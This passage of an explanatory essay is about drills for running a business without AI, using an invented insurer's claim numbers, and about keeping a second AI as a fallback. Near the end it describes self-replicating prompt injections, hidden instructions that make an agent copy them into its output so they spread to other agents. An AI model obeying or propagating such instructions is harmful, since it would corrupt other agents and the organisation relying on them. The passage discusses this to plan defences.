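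One named manager can end the exercise at any time and must end it if an urgent claim has waited four hours. Engineers should test beforehand that they can switch the AI back on, because Google once found that its procedure for undoing a test didn't work. If the manager stops the exercise at 2pm, the insurer should record that the team coped until 2pm instead of marking the day as cancelled.

The insurer could repeat the exercise every six months with the same pass mark, and leave the most experienced assessor out of some rounds, as Google does with key staff. It should also repeat the exercise whenever the AI takes over more of the work. If a better model let the same team settle 2,000 claims a day, the 300 they can settle by hand would fall from 30 percent of the work to 15 percent, even though nobody had lost any skill.

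### Skilled staff and too many claims

In the same invented example, every assessor might judge each claim perfectly and the insurer would still be in trouble.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claims settled per assessor per day | 50 | 15 |
| Claims settled by the team of 20 per day | 1,000 | 300 |
| Backlog after 3 working days | 0 | 2,100 |
| Backlog after 30 working days | 0 | 21,000 |
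| Assessors needed for 1,000 claims a day | 20 | 67 |

The team can handle 300 claims a day, so it would pass on an ordinary day, when 250 claims cannot wait. But after a storm there might be 350 urgent claims in a day, and the team would fail even if nobody made a mistake.

More training would help only a little. If practice made the assessors a third faster, they would settle 400 claims a day and leave 600 unsettled. The insurer would do better to plan which claims to postpone, simplify the rules for small ones, or arrange to borrow assessors from another firm.

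If overtime let the team settle 1,100 claims a day instead of 1,000 once the AI returned, it would also need 21 working days to clear the backlog of 2,100 claims from a three-day outage.

Working without AI permanently is much harder than doing so for three days. The insurer would need 47 more assessors, and if hiring and training them took six months, about 91,000 claims would pile up in the meantime. It could pass the three-day exercise and still be unable to end its use of AI within a reasonable time. A plan for leaving the supplier would also have to cover the hiring and the backlog.

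### The case against switching AI off

Exercises reduce output. Each assessor who works without AI settles 35 fewer claims a day, so four of them working this way for a week would delay 700 claims. A day with the whole team working this way would delay another 700. Some customers would be paid late because of a problem the insurer created, and a tired assessor might wrongly refuse a claim.

The insurer can reduce the harm from a drill by taking urgent claims first, checking refusals before sending them, and keeping a few staff with AI access on standby. But the drill is worthwhile only if the organization needs to keep working during an outage. If customers could wait three days without much harm, the insurer should instead test whether it can stop and restart in an orderly way, which is cheaper. A hospital or power plant has much more reason to practise working without AI.

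Another objection is that staff can prepare, so the exercise will show them at their best. Some preparation, such as writing a good manual, also helps in a real outage. But a manager might hold back difficult claims until the following week or cancel everyone's holidays, which helps only during the exercise. To check for this, the insurer can compare the number and difficulty of claims settled in the weeks before, during and after the exercise. It can also look separately at the first two hours, before anyone has had time to reread the manual.

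A programmer who writes good code may still be unable to repair code that an AI wrote, because no person ever understood it. The engineers in Reed's incident had a similar problem with an AI's translation.

A team could test this by repairing real faults without AI, half of them in code that people wrote and half in code that AI wrote. Suppose its programmers repair eight of ten faults in the human-written code but only three of ten in the AI-written code. They can still program, so a general programming course would be a waste of time. They may need simpler code, better explanations of it, or a rule that somebody must understand a change before it goes into service. The gap might also exist just because the AI-written code is newer or more complicated, so the team should choose faults of similar difficulty.

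### Another AI as the fallback

For some work, people are no longer a realistic fallback. If thousands of AI agents maintain software that no team could read in a year, a drill that switches them all off would mostly confirm that people can't replace them. A second AI system may then be the only way to continue the work, and the delegation can still be reversible if that system is ready to take over.

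But the second system has to be independent of the first. Suppose two AI services are each unavailable 1 percent of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for less than an hour a year. If half of each one's downtime comes from something they share, such as a data centre, both will be down together for about 44 hours a year. Models can share a cloud provider even if they come from different companies, or flaws from training if they come from the same one.

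The standby agents may also be vulnerable to the same attack. According to 北京商报, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had produced self-replicating prompt injections in simulated environments. These are hidden instructions that make an AI agent copy them into its output, so that they spread to other agents that read it. OpenAI said it had seen no effect outside the simulations. But if such an attack spread through a company's documents, the standby agents might read them and fail in the same way.

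A company can test a standby AI by disconnecting the usual one, running the standby on last month's cases, and comparing the two sets of results. It should then let the standby handle real work for a day, because rerunning old cases does not test whether the standby can cope with the full volume or connect to the company's other systems.

People still have to decide when to switch and recognize when neither system can be trusted. They could practise on cases where the two AIs disagree, some of which should have answers experts have already verified. They also need practice on cases where both AIs make the same mistake, because there would be no disagreement to alert them. If the home insurer lost confidence in both its systems, its 20 assessors could again settle only 300 claims a day, and they would need to know which claims to settle first.
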